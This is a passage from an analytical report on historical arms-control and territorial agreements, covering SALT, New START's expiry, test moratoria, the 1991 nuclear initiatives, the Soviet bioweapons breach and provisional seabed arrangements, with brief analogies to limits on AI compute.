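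Meanwhile the two governments argued about compliance. SALT II allowed each side one new type of light land-based missile, and American officials said the Soviet SS-25 was a second new type. Soviet officials called it an upgrade of an old missile, the SS-13. Soviet engineers also encrypted the radio data that missiles sent back during tests. The treaty banned this only where it impeded verification, so the two sides could argue about how much encryption was allowed. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, count both the SS-25 and the encryption as Soviet violations.

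A radar near Krasnoyarsk was a clearer case. It broke the ABM Treaty, the other agreement of 1972, which limited missile defences. Soviet officials conceded this in 1989. But American analysts had found the radar only in 1983, several years after work on it began, even though it was a very large building.

SALT II would have expired by its own terms on 31 December 1985. On 27 May 1986 Reagan announced that the United States would no longer plan its forces around the SALT limits, citing Soviet violations. That November the air force put into service a cruise-missile bomber that took the country one over the limit of 1,320.

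Egel and Vaynman write that the violations did not cause either SALT II or the ABM Treaty to collapse. That seems right about the ABM Treaty, but for SALT II it is hard to reconcile with Reagan's announcement unless the violations were a pretext. They may partly have been, since some of his officials had wanted to drop SALT II from the start. Egel and Vaynman are persuasive on the larger point that the quarrel did not stop the two countries from banning intermediate-range missiles in 1987.

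### New START loses its inspectors

New START, by contrast, began with inspections and regular data exchanges. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Warheads in storage did not count, as the Russian state news agency TASS points out in its background note *FACTBOX*. Each side could therefore keep a reserve to load onto its missiles later.

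The United States and Russia disputed compliance with New START despite inspections. The United States met the limits partly by disabling launch tubes on submarines and converting some B-52 bombers to a non-nuclear role. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reports in *The New START Treaty* (2026) that Moscow refused to accept the conversion of 56 tubes and 41 bombers and claimed that the United States was 101 over the limit.

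The treaty then lost its verification in stages:

- In 2020 inspections stopped because of the COVID-19 pandemic. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) notes that they never resumed.
- In August 2022 Russia formally closed its sites to inspectors. It complained that sanctions and flight bans kept its own inspectors out of the United States.
- In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Russia said it would respect the numerical limits.
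- In March 2023, as Isachenkov (2023), in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, reported, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces.

Russia's last declaration, for 1 September 2022, listed 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the New START ceiling. Washington stopped its own verification measures in response to Russia's suspension of the treaty. It also regarded the suspension as a violation, because New START had no provision for one, while Russia relied on the general law of treaties. For its last three years, New START was therefore also a limit monitored from a distance. Fella and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that both countries were still understood to be keeping to the treaty's numerical limits.

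### The offer of a voluntary year

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep the limits for one more year if the United States did the same. Donald Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but did not formally reply for months. According to Newsmax's *Russia Says It Won't Breach Limits of Expired Nuclear Treaty* (2026), he then declined the proposal. TRT World (2026) quotes him calling New START a "badly negotiated deal" and reports that he wanted a modernised treaty that included China. Beijing refused, saying its arsenal was much smaller.

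On 5 February 2026, the day New START expired, the news site Axios reported that American and Russian negotiators in Abu Dhabi had discussed observing the treaty's limits for at least six more months. *The Aftermath*, a commentary by the Federation of American Scientists, cautioned that neither president had agreed to this and that Axios did not say whether there would be any verification. Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said the next day that it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere". Neither government confirmed an understanding.

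Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast on arms control, took the reported handshake agreement seriously but doubted that it would restrain anyone. They were as concerned about definitions as about inspectors. The treaty had defined what counted as a deployed weapon, and once it lapsed each side could decide for itself. Lewis expected American submarines to leave port with more warheads than before and said the Russians would not know.

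Lavrov's conditional promise of 11 February 2026 resembles Vance's statement of 1977, but only Russia made the promise this time, and no talks were under way. In 1977 both governments made it, and they were close to agreeing on a successor.

(Many accounts of the expiry said that it left the two countries without binding limits on these arsenals for the first time since 1972. Lewis mentions a correction from Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START: there was an earlier gap after SALT I expired, because SALT II never came into force. The ABM Treaty still limited missile defences in those years, so the answer depends on what one counts.)

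### Where both sides stand in late 2026

Russia and the United States have not moved closer to agreement. Vedomosti's *Рябков* (2026) reports that Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in July that Washington had bet on an arms race after refusing to keep the central limits voluntarily. On 5 August, about when a six-month understanding would have run out, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source as saying there was no dialogue and Moscow saw no point in new initiatives. Putin nonetheless said on 1 October that Russia was ready to return to talks. On 20 October, Vedomosti reported that Moscow had received no answer to its proposals.

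Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), however, they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The next day Ryabkov told Interfax that he saw no grounds to expect formal negotiations soon, either with the United States alone or with China as well (*Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*). The year of interim limits that Putin offered ends on 5 February 2027.

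The current size of the arsenals is harder to establish. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook explains that the treaty's expiry ended the official data on deployed forces and that its own figures are now estimates. According to The News, SIPRI estimates that each side has more than 1,700 deployed warheads. These figures exceed the treaty's limit of 1,550 but aren't evidence of a breach, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry, whereas FAS, whose researchers produce similar estimates, also counts the weapons stored at bomber bases.

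The figure of about 2,600 Russian warheads that an American admiral gave Congress in March 2026 is no better as evidence. Grey Dynamics' *Signal and Substance* compares it with an FAS estimate of 1,796 deployed warheads, but the admiral's figure included warheads that were not deployed.

The estimates also can't prove compliance, because some of them assume it. In its May 2026 tables, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) estimates that each Russian SS-18 carries only five warheads, reasoning that Russia had to reduce the load to meet the New START limit. An estimate built this way will stay within the limit whether or not Russia does. Dmitry Stefanovich, a Russian analyst who contributed to *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), wrote in March that Russia's restraint still appeared to hold "to some extent", and an outsider can't say much more than that.

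Either country could exceed the limit without building new missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2025* (2025) estimated that Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60% by loading stored ones. Russia could arm bombers within hours or days, but submarines could take months and land-based missiles several years. Howard (2026) wrote in October, in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries*, that each of the US Navy's 14 Ohio-class submarines still had 20 of its 24 missile tubes working. The four disabled tubes on each submarine account for the 56 that Russia had complained about. Lewis thinks the navy could reopen them fairly easily.

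Russian restraint, if it has lasted, may be partly due to difficulty building new missiles. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) describes years of delays and failed tests in the programme for the Sarmat, the missile meant to replace the SS-18. If such problems prevent Russia from building more missiles for now, it gives up little by promising not to.

### An interim deal that had inspectors

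By contrast, the interim nuclear deal with Iran let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit the country's two main enrichment plants every day. Iran agreed on the deal, called the Joint Plan of Action, in November 2013 with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. It was to run for six months, and the parties could renew it. Iran stopped enriching uranium above 5% and diluted or converted its stock of uranium enriched to nearly 20%, which would have been quicker to turn into bomb fuel. In return it got limited relief from sanctions, including access to frozen oil money in instalments.

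The parties extended the plan twice and reached a fuller agreement in July 2015. Daily access cut the time needed to detect a violation at those plants to days, and Iran stood to lose its next instalment if it cheated. Other factors also contributed. Sanctions were badly hurting Iran's economy, and American and Iranian officials had already made progress in secret talks.

The fuller agreement also let the parties respond to a breach without leaving. Egel and Vaynman explain that the other parties could restore sanctions and lift them again if Iran came back into compliance, whereas governments usually respond to cheating on an arms treaty by abandoning it. The United States still withdrew in May 2018, while inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Even if inspections reassure one government that its rival isn't cheating, the next government may not want the deal.

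### What the American and Soviet limits had in common

SALT I and SALT II limited things that satellites could count, such as silos and submarines, which are large and take a long time to build. Detecting new construction some months late mattered little if the other side could start building too before the new weapons were ready. New START's limit on warheads is much harder to monitor because the warheads already exist and a crew can load them out of sight.

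Even so, a few hundred extra warheads would probably not win a war. Both countries keep missiles on submarines that could retaliate after an attack, so a cheater would gain little lasting advantage. In the compliance condition, its payoff after discovery would be hardly better than in an even race. A secret lead in AI might be worth far more, which would make the same lag in detection much less tolerable.

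The two arsenals were also roughly equal overall in each period, though not in every category. In 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers, but the United States had more warheads and bombers, so each could regard the bargain as fair. China, with about 620 warheads by SIPRI's estimate, has no such reason to accept a common ceiling, and the growth of its arsenal gives Washington a reason to want the freedom to deploy more weapons than a two-way limit allows.

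The 1972 freeze also barely constrained the United States, which had not planned to add any launchers before 1977. American compliance in those years is therefore weak evidence that an unverified promise can restrain a state that wants to build. Soviet compliance is stronger evidence because the Soviet Union was still building in 1972, but both countries could go on adding warheads. A cap on compute would similarly allow growth in anything it did not cover.

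There are too few cases to tell which conditions made the limits hold. Apart from the Iranian case, the nuclear limits were all between the United States and the Soviet Union or, later, Russia. Countable launchers, slow construction and rough parity were nearly always present together, so the cases don't show whether a limit would have held without one of them. The Iranian case differs in having inspectors, but it also differs in the size of the parties, the weapons at stake and the money on offer.

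## Matched restraint and bans that nobody could check

Satellites could count the launchers that SALT I and SALT II limited, but rival states have also promised restraint over things that are much harder to count from above, such as the output of uranium plants, warheads in bunkers and germs in laboratories. They made some of these promises in matching statements and others in treaties that provided for no inspectors. Several of the promises lasted for years, but the Soviet Union used one of them as cover for the largest biological weapons programme in history.

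### Restraint by example

On 20 April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the United States would produce less enriched uranium, which, like plutonium, fuels nuclear weapons. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech, this and earlier cuts would together lower enriched uranium output by 40% and plutonium output by 20%. In Moscow the same day, Nikita Khrushchev announced Soviet cuts.

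The American and Soviet governments had failed for years to agree on a verified halt to production. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010) describes how President Eisenhower proposed one while the United States was far ahead. He expected inspection to give Washington "broad access all through the Soviet Union". Moscow refused to stop before it had caught up.

The 1964 cuts avoided both problems because each side chose its own reduction and nobody inspected it. In *Oral Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Johnson*, Khrushchev wrote that the Soviet Union would base the size of its cut on its own calculation of NATO's output. He promised to stop building two large plutonium reactors but gave no figure for uranium. He called the method "mutual example" and suggested using it for troop withdrawals from Germany next.

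The United States gave up little. Johnson described the materials as "unneeded" in remarks published by The American Presidency Project. What the Soviet Union gave up is harder to judge, because Khrushchev named no starting level for uranium and outsiders could not measure what the plants produced. The episode shows only that rivals can coordinate a cut that at least one of them already wants.

The American psychologist Charles Osgood had published a theory of such exchanges in 1962, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a series of small conciliatory steps, invites its rival to match them, and carries them out on schedule even if the rival hasn't yet replied. Each step should be easy for the rival to observe and too small to endanger the state that takes it. If the rival responds in kind, the steps get larger. If the rival takes advantage,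 the state answers in proportion and then tries again. Throughout, it keeps enough force to retaliate against an attack. Osgood's method could help two governments that misjudge each other's intentions. It helps less against a rival that understands the offer and would still rather arm. The 1964 cuts also didn't meet his condition that the rival can observe each step.

### Stopping nuclear tests

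A nuclear explosion is much easier to observe than a fall in uranium production, especially above ground. On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. McDonnell (2023), in *Working with the Adversary*, recounts that a joint moratorium took seven months to arrange and followed many hurried tests. The moratorium then held for nearly three years while the governments negotiated a test ban treaty.

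The promises weakened during that time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower said that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first nuclear bomb in February 1960. Scientists at Los Alamos also ran underground experiments that released tiny amounts of nuclear energy, which they did not count as tests.

At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. US intelligence analysts concluded that Moscow had probably decided to do so in late July, partly because of the Berlin crisis. But according to the State Department's *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. The Soviet Union then carried out more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion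 ever. The United States responded with a small underground test on 15 September but did not resume atmospheric testing until April 1962.

Moscow therefore gained a lead of several months without needing to test in secret. A CIA (1961) estimate left open whether it had also done so. By watching for explosions, Washington could tell that the moratorium was holding, but not how quickly the Soviet Union could resume testing. Because of this experience, when a treaty banned all but underground tests in 1963, American military leaders insisted that the country stay ready to resume the banned ones.

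Mikhail Gorbachev tried again in 1985. On 28 July he wrote to Ronald Reagan that the Soviet Union would stop testing from 6 August until 1 January, and for longer if the United States stopped too. He made the offer public the next day. Bidgood and Revill record that he kept extending the halt, to about 19 months in all, while the United States conducted more than 20 tests.

Reagan's officials had several reasons for not joining the Soviet halt in testing. They remembered the Soviet Union's return to testing in 1961, and some thought it had rushed through an unusual number of tests just before this latest halt. The United States was also developing new nuclear weapons and a missile defence system, and some officials thought Gorbachev wanted to hold these back. In December 1985 Reagan concluded that the United States would have to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons for its security.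 Better verification alone would therefore probably not have persuaded him to stop testing.

Reagan invited Soviet experts to measure an American nuclear test. Test specialists from the two governments met six times in 1986 and 1987, and in 1988 the governments measured explosions at each other's sites. In 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of underground explosions. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive these talks, although relations were improving for other reasons too.

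Later test moratoria have lasted much longer. The United States stopped testing in 1992, and India and Pakistan have observed moratoria since 1998. All three moratoria were still in place when Bidgood and Revill wrote in March 2026, although the 1996 treaty banning all tests has never come into force. Earthquake sensors around the world would detect all but the smallest explosions, so a state that tests can expect its rivals to know within hours.

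### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

In 1991 a unilateral offer did get a quick reply. That August, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. The coup failed within days, but it left President George H. W. Bush worried about who controlled the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons. His officials worried most about short-range, or tactical, weapons because they were small, easy to move and widely dispersed. These included artillery shells, land mines and warheads for short-range missiles.

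George H. W. Bush, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin made four announcements, now known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union had signed in July 1991, was to limit each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules.

| Date | Leader | Main steps on short-range weapons | Main steps on long-range weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 1991 | Bush | Destroy all ground-launched weapons; remove those on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft | Take bombers off alert; cancel two mobile missiles and a new missile for bombers |
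| 5 October 1991 | Gorbachev | Destroy artillery shells, mines and short-range missile warheads; put naval and air-defence weapons in storage and destroy some of them | Take 503 missiles off alert; go down to 5,000 warheads |
| 28 January 1992 | Bush | None | Stop making the Peacekeeper missile and a new submarine warhead; build only 20 B-2 bombers |
| 29 January 1992 | Boris Yeltsin | Destroy half of the air-defence and air-launched weapons and a third of the naval ones | Stop making two types of bomber and the current long-range cruise missiles |

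In *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, Koch (2018) stresses how fast the initiatives moved. Bush told Gorbachev of his plans only hours before he announced them. On 5 October an American team landed in Moscow to argue for a positive reply, and Soviet officials handed its leader the speech that Gorbachev would give that evening. Some steps took effect at once. On 28 September, the day after Bush's speech, American crews taxied their bombers away from the alert areas at 11 bases, as Koch describes in an earlier case study of the same title (2012).

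The American stockpile, including long-range weapons, fell from 21,392 warheads in December 1990 to 10,979 in December 1994. Koch gives the initiatives most of the credit for these reductions.

The total for both countries is less certain. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, writes that the two sides withdrew perhaps 17,000 tactical weapons. He also cites estimates by Joshua Handler, a researcher at Princeton, which put the American tactical stockpile at 7,165 in 1991 and 1,670 in 2001. Handler's estimate for the Soviet and then Russian stockpile falls from between 15,000 and 21,700 to 3,590. These estimates imply a combined reduction of about 16,900 to 23,600, so Corin's figure is near the bottom of the range. Sokov and Potter, in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992*, put the total at 25,000 or more. Much of the uncertainty comes from the Soviet starting figure, which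 Moscow never published.

Even the American numbers are not entirely consistent. Corin notes that the United States was supposed to have 850 warheads for its Lance missiles, yet official records show that it had dismantled 1,170 by 1997.

### Disputes over what Russia had done

The pledges soon led to arguments. Gorbachev had promised to move naval weapons to "central storage", which American officials took to mean sites far from the ships. Sokov and Potter explain that Russia meant any storage site run by the defence ministry's nuclear weapons department, and that some of these sites were at naval bases.

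Yeltsin's pledges were also fractions of an undisclosed total. In 2004 Russian diplomats said that Russia had cut its tactical weapons by 75%, but that figure means little without a starting number. At first the two governments sent each other detailed progress reports. According to Koch, the Russian reports became less informative over time, and the exchange eventually stopped.

Russia's view of its own obligation also changed. In late 2004 a foreign ministry official called the pledges a "goodwill" gesture that did not bind Russia, but in February 2018 the ministry said they remained fully relevant. Between those statements, a Russian general announced that the country had finished destroying its ground-launched warheads. Sokov and Potter think Russia most likely completed the promised cuts two or three years after denying that it was bound to make them.

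A treaty might have settled some of these arguments. Sokov and Potter report that the Soviet response in 1991 included an offer to negotiate a legally binding, verifiable treaty on tactical weapons. The United States was not ready for such talks, and the Soviet Union broke up within three months. Bush had good reason to act before negotiating, since he feared losing track of the weapons, but talks could have followed the first withdrawals. They might not have succeeded, because inspectors would have had to enter warhead stores to count the remaining weapons, and neither country had ever allowed that.

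### How much was commitment

Before Bush spoke, many American officers already wanted to get rid of these weapons. The military's Joint Staff had recommended scrapping nuclear artillery, which Corin describes as expensive, prone to trouble and largely obsolete. Bidgood and Revill note that the navy was already interested in taking nuclear cruise missiles off its surface ships. The Senate had just voted against funding the three long-range missile programmes that Bush cancelled. His administration was prepared to carry out nearly the whole package even if Moscow did nothing.

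Some Soviet concessions gave up just as little. Koch points out that the submarines Gorbachev promised to retire were already due for retirement under START, and that the Soviet Union probably couldn't have afforded to keep 6,000 warheads. Gorbachev also took bombers off alert that had not routinely been on alert. A Soviet official estimated that the October measures would save 11 billion roubles.

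Both governments mostly kept the weapons they still wanted. Gorbachev proposed that each side also store the nuclear weapons for its tactical aircraft. That would have removed American bombs from Europe, and Washington refused. Civilian officials at the Pentagon insisted on storing the navy's nuclear cruise missiles instead of destroying them, and the United States did not decide to scrap them until 2010.

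The initiatives still made a difference. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary, and his staff had wanted to keep some of the weapons that Bush withdrew. Senior officials in Moscow doubted the American offer and had to be persuaded that it was genuine. Koch also suggests that the other Soviet republics were more willing to send weapons to Russia if Russia was going to destroy them. The pledges probably made the cuts faster and more thorough, but they don't show that a promise can restrain a government that wants to keep its weapons. Russia went on cutting after 2004, when it said it was no longer bound, which suggests that the promise was not the main reason for the cuts.

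Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, say it is certain that the United States removed nuclear weapons from its surface ships, because its military plans and purchases are open enough for anyone to check. They think Russia probably did the same, but they are much less confident about it.

### A hidden breach

The United States renounced biological weapons on its own in November 1969. President Nixon's science advisers had told him that germs acted slowly, worked unreliably in the field and did not keep well in storage. The country kept its chemical weapons and had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Starting in July 1971, it destroyed its biological stocks and converted its laboratories, with wide press coverage. It later invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted site.

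Nixon's decision helped lead to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Britain had proposed a stronger text, but Bidgood and Revill describe how American and Soviet negotiators weakened it, apparently because they cared more about the nuclear talks then under way.

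The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. It set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, which worked on weapons based on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but the West learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

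Detection therefore took about 17 years, counting from the signing to Pasechnik's defection. Few agreements could survive a lag that long if a party wanted to cheat. American restraint didn't depend on detection in the same way, because Washington had decided it had little use for these weapons.

American openness also helped. In 1975 a Senate inquiry revealed that a CIA officer had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks. The Soviet Union had no independent legislature or press that could expose such a breach.

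The secret programme did not give the Soviet Union a decisive advantage over its rivals, who still had nuclear weapons. That limited the harm to the United States, but the convention did not, since nothing in it would have stopped a more useful weapon from going undetected for just as long.

### An open exit

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 failed in a different way. It capped the total tonnage of battleships and similar large warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The parties also agreed not to build such ships for ten years, with a few exceptions. A treaty signed in London in 1930 extended limits to smaller warships.

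Japan and Italy cheated by building several cruisers over the limit of 10,000 tons per ship, which a foreign observer could not easily judge by eye. But Japan left the system openly. Many of its naval officers resented the lower ceiling, and by the early 1930s they had more influence than those who thought Japan would lose an unlimited race. In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. In November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the weight the treaty had allowed.

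Inspectors could not have prevented Japan's withdrawal, because Japan announced it openly. In the formal model, a state that gives notice before it builds has a detection lag of zero, so cheating is no longer the problem. The model also assumes that both sides prefer the limit to an open race. Japan's leaders no longer preferred the limit, but they misjudged the race, and American shipyards outbuilt theirs by a wide margin.

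Verification protects mainly against hidden breaches. A state needs other safeguards against a rival that leaves openly. A notice period gives the state time to respond if the weapons take longer to build than the notice lasts. The state can also keep shipyards or test sites ready, so that the rival gains little of a head start by leaving. A bond that the departing state forfeits makes leaving more expensive, and regular renegotiation can help when one party resents the terms.

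The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 combined two dangers, secret preparation and open withdrawal with almost no notice. Guarding against both requires a way to detect preparations and the ability to respond quickly. The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives protected against neither danger, since they included no inspections and either country could drop its pledges without telling the other.

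In an even weaker pledge, Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed in 1994 that their countries would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other from the end of May. Neither side could check the target data in the other's guidance computers, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. The pledge had some symbolic value and may have made an accidental launch slightly less dangerous, but it did not limit either country's ability to attack. Both sides could easily keep the pledge because breaking it would have gained them nothing before a war, and it would no longer have mattered once a war began.

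### When a rival matches a step

Bidgood and Revill, writing for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, compared the 1969 renunciation, the 1985 moratorium and the 1991 initiatives to see when unilateral steps succeed. They conclude that a rival is more likely to respond in kind if both sides are at a similar stage of modernising their weapons. In 1985 the United States was in the middle of a build-up, while the Soviet build-up had slowed. By 1991 both countries had largely finished theirs.

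They also recommend steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse. They advise governments to build on recent agreements and to explain an offer privately before publicising it. Reagan's officials distrusted Gorbachev's moratorium partly because he announced it a day after writing to the president.

These cases give only weak support to the advice about private notice. Gorbachev gave Reagan a day's warning in 1985 and got a refusal, whereas Bush gave Gorbachev only hours in 1991 and got a generous reply. Bush sent a diplomat to explain the plan and then telephoned, but he also knew Gorbachev well, and both governments wanted cuts at the time. Bidgood and Revill accept that they cannot tell whether the personal contact, the good relationship or the size of the offer mattered most. They also warn that three American and Soviet cases are enough to suggest hypotheses but not to establish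 general rules.

McDonnell's study shares the weakness of resting on three cases, all from the early Cold War. McDonnell finds that nuclear cooperation lasts longer when neither side expects to gain an advantage over the other, leaders think far ahead and cheating is hard to conceal. The 1991 initiatives fit this finding only in part, because either country could easily have hidden warheads. They may have lasted because neither had much reason to hide any.

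More recent offers have mostly gone unmatched. In 2022 the United States promised not to destroy satellites in tests of ground-launched missiles. Such tests scatter debris that other countries can track, so a breach would be obvious, yet neither Russia nor China has made the same promise. Tong Zhao, a contributor to the UNIDIR study, thinks both countries now tend to oppose an idea because Washington proposed it, and suggests that countries outside the rivalry should take the lead.

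In 2019, as the treaty banning intermediate-range missiles was collapsing, Russia made its own promise not to deploy such missiles in any region before the United States did. It officially ended this moratorium in August 2025. Dmitry Stefanovich writes in the same study that the promise somewhat slowed the arms race in Europe, but he also mentions the objection that Russia may simply have lacked the capacity to build the missiles. NATO governments said that Russia had already deployed one of the banned types.

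### Showing compliance unasked

Unilateral promises usually leave the rival to find out for itself whether the other side is keeping them. Patton and Podvig propose that the state making the promise should demonstrate that it is keeping it, which they call demonstrative verification. The state would publish a precise commitment and a fixed procedure for proving it, and outsiders would check the result with commercial satellites or other tools that anyone can use. (The name stretches the word "verification", since the other side has not agreed to the procedure.)

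Their most detailed example is a state that promises to keep no more than 100 missiles in 300 silos. It wants to prove that 200 silos are empty without revealing which ones:

1. The state publishes the locations of all 300 silos and draws up a secret list of 200 empty ones.
2. It turns each entry on the secret list into a hash, a string of characters computed from the entry, and publishes the hashes. Outsiders can't work back from a hash to the silo, but the state can't change an entry later without the hash giving it away. (Each entry needs a secret random string as well, or outsiders could compute the hashes for all 300 silos and compare.)
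3. Every six months a public source of random numbers, such as the EuroMillions lottery, picks two entries. The state reveals both, which makes it riskier to list the same silo twice, and a second draw picks one of the two.
4. A day later the state opens that silo, and satellites photograph it or scan it with radar.

If the state cheats and keeps 150 missiles, 50 of the 200 silos on its list are loaded, so each draw has a one-in-four chance of picking a loaded one. The chance of escaping every draw is about 32% over two years (four draws) and 10% over four years (eight draws). The state could instead unload the extra missiles before each draw and reload them afterwards. Patton and Podvig calculate that this would take 100 operations every six months, which other countries would probably notice.

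The day between the draw and the opening of the silo may be too long. Patton and Podvig say it would not be enough time to remove the missile, but they estimate that a crew needs several hours to take off the warheads and several more to lift out the missile. The scheme therefore also needs either satellites watching the chosen silo during that day or a shorter gap.

A second proposal could have helped with the disputes over the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. A state would block the entrances to its warhead stores with heavy objects, such as metal containers, that show up clearly on satellite radar. If the objects stayed in place, this would show that no warheads had been taken out through those entrances, even at a naval base, but not how many were inside.

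A rival can always refuse to be convinced. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile that the United States said violated the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The United States and most NATO governments stayed away, and looking at the missile on the ground could not have shown its range. Patton and Podvig want a fixed public procedure partly because a state that improvises a display decides for itself what others see.

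The approach works best for objects on a complete, known list, such as missile silos or perhaps declared data centres. It can show that a particular silo is empty, but it can't rule out a secret site elsewhere. Bidgood and Revill cite a Russian academic, Sergei Rogov, who said that the Soviet military would not have believed the American renunciation of biological weapons whatever the United States did to prove it. Soviet officers who suspected a hidden American laboratory would have learned little from touring one that had openly closed.

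## Provisional boundaries and postponed settlements in territorial disputes

Soldiers crossing a border are much easier to see than germs in a laboratory, so territorial disputes show how provisional agreements fare when secrecy is not the main problem. Some of these agreements have lasted more than sixty years, while others broke down even though each side could see what the other was doing.

### The "without prejudice" clause

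A state can weaken its claim to territory by doing nothing. In 1962 the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thailand had gone decades without objecting to a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side. Governments therefore protest, patrol and plant flags even in places they would otherwise leave alone.

In a "without prejudice" clause, the parties agree that whatever either of them does or tolerates before a settlement will neither strengthen nor weaken its final claim. Neither party then has to act or object just to protect its claim.

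Suppose two states dispute an area worth 100 and each expects to get half of it in the end. Patrolling costs 4. If only one state patrols, its expected share rises to 60 and the other's falls to 40. Each does better by patrolling, whether or not the other does, so both patrol and each ends up with 46. If patrols have no legal effect, both states can skip them and keep 50 each.

The clause reduces the incentive to commit a breach, whereas inspection makes a breach easier to discover. If a patrol gains a state nothing, its rival does not need to know whether the patrol took place, so a delay in detecting it no longer matters.

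But the clause cancels only the legal gain from occupying a valley or drilling for gas. The state still has the valley or the gas. The clause also matters less if the two sides will settle the dispute by bargaining rather than in court, since possession is an advantage in bargaining even with the clause in place.

### Antarctica

By the 1950s seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica, and the claims of Argentina, Chile and Britain overlapped. The United States and the Soviet Union had made no claims but reserved the right to. In 1952 Argentine troops at Hope Bay fired over the heads of a British party that had come to rebuild a base there.

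Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty on 1 December 1959. Under Article IV, as printed in the United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), no party gives up a claim or a basis for one, and no party has to recognise anyone else's. Nothing a state does while the treaty is in force can support or undermine a claim, so Britain could ignore an Argentine hut without weakening its own claim. No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

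The treaty also bans military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions, and it does provide for verifying these bans. The original signatories, and later members that do substantial research in Antarctica, may send observers to any station at any time and fly over any area. Each party must also give advance notice of its expeditions. Inspection was easy to accept because the governments had few military secrets in Antarctica to expose. They hardly faced the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe.

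Low stakes probably explain much of the Antarctic Treaty's success. Antarctica was expensive to reach and nobody was extracting minerals there, so a cheater had little to gain. In 1991 the parties agreed to ban mining, which removed one possible future reason to cheat.

The treaty has no end date, and leaving it is slow. Since it reached thirty years in force, any government with inspection rights has been able to call a conference to review it, but none has. If a conference approved an amendment that then failed to take effect within two years, a party could leave by giving two years' notice.

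Some claimants have nonetheless hedged. In late 1977 Argentina flew a pregnant woman to one of its Antarctic bases, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first child known to have been born on the continent. Article IV gives the birth no legal weight, but a government may doubt that others would respect the article if the treaty collapsed.

### Shared seabeds

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives a coastal state rights to resources in a zone extending up to 200 nautical miles from its shore. Where coasts are less than 400 nautical miles apart, these zones overlap. Until the states agree on a boundary, Article 74(3) requires them to make every effort to reach "provisional arrangements of a practical nature" and not to jeopardise or hamper a final agreement. These arrangements have no legal effect on the final boundary. Article 83(3) sets the same rules for the continental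 shelf, the seabed that extends from the coast.

Many disputed areas have no such arrangement. Barrett and Burke's *Report on the Obligations of States under Articles 74(3) and 83(3)* examines what the duty not to hamper agreement requires in those areas. In 2007 an arbitral tribunal in a case between Guyana and Suriname distinguished permitted from prohibited activities roughly by whether the other side could still get back what it had before. A state may generally survey a disputed seabed with sound waves, but it may not drill exploratory wells on its own, because drilling changes the seabed permanently.

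Malaysia and Thailand have one of the most successful provisional arrangements. They disagreed about how a tiny Thai islet affected their boundary in the Gulf of Thailand, which left about 7,250 square kilometres in dispute. In 1979 they agreed to develop the area's oil and gas together for fifty years and to share costs and income equally. If they have not settled the boundary by then, the arrangement continues.

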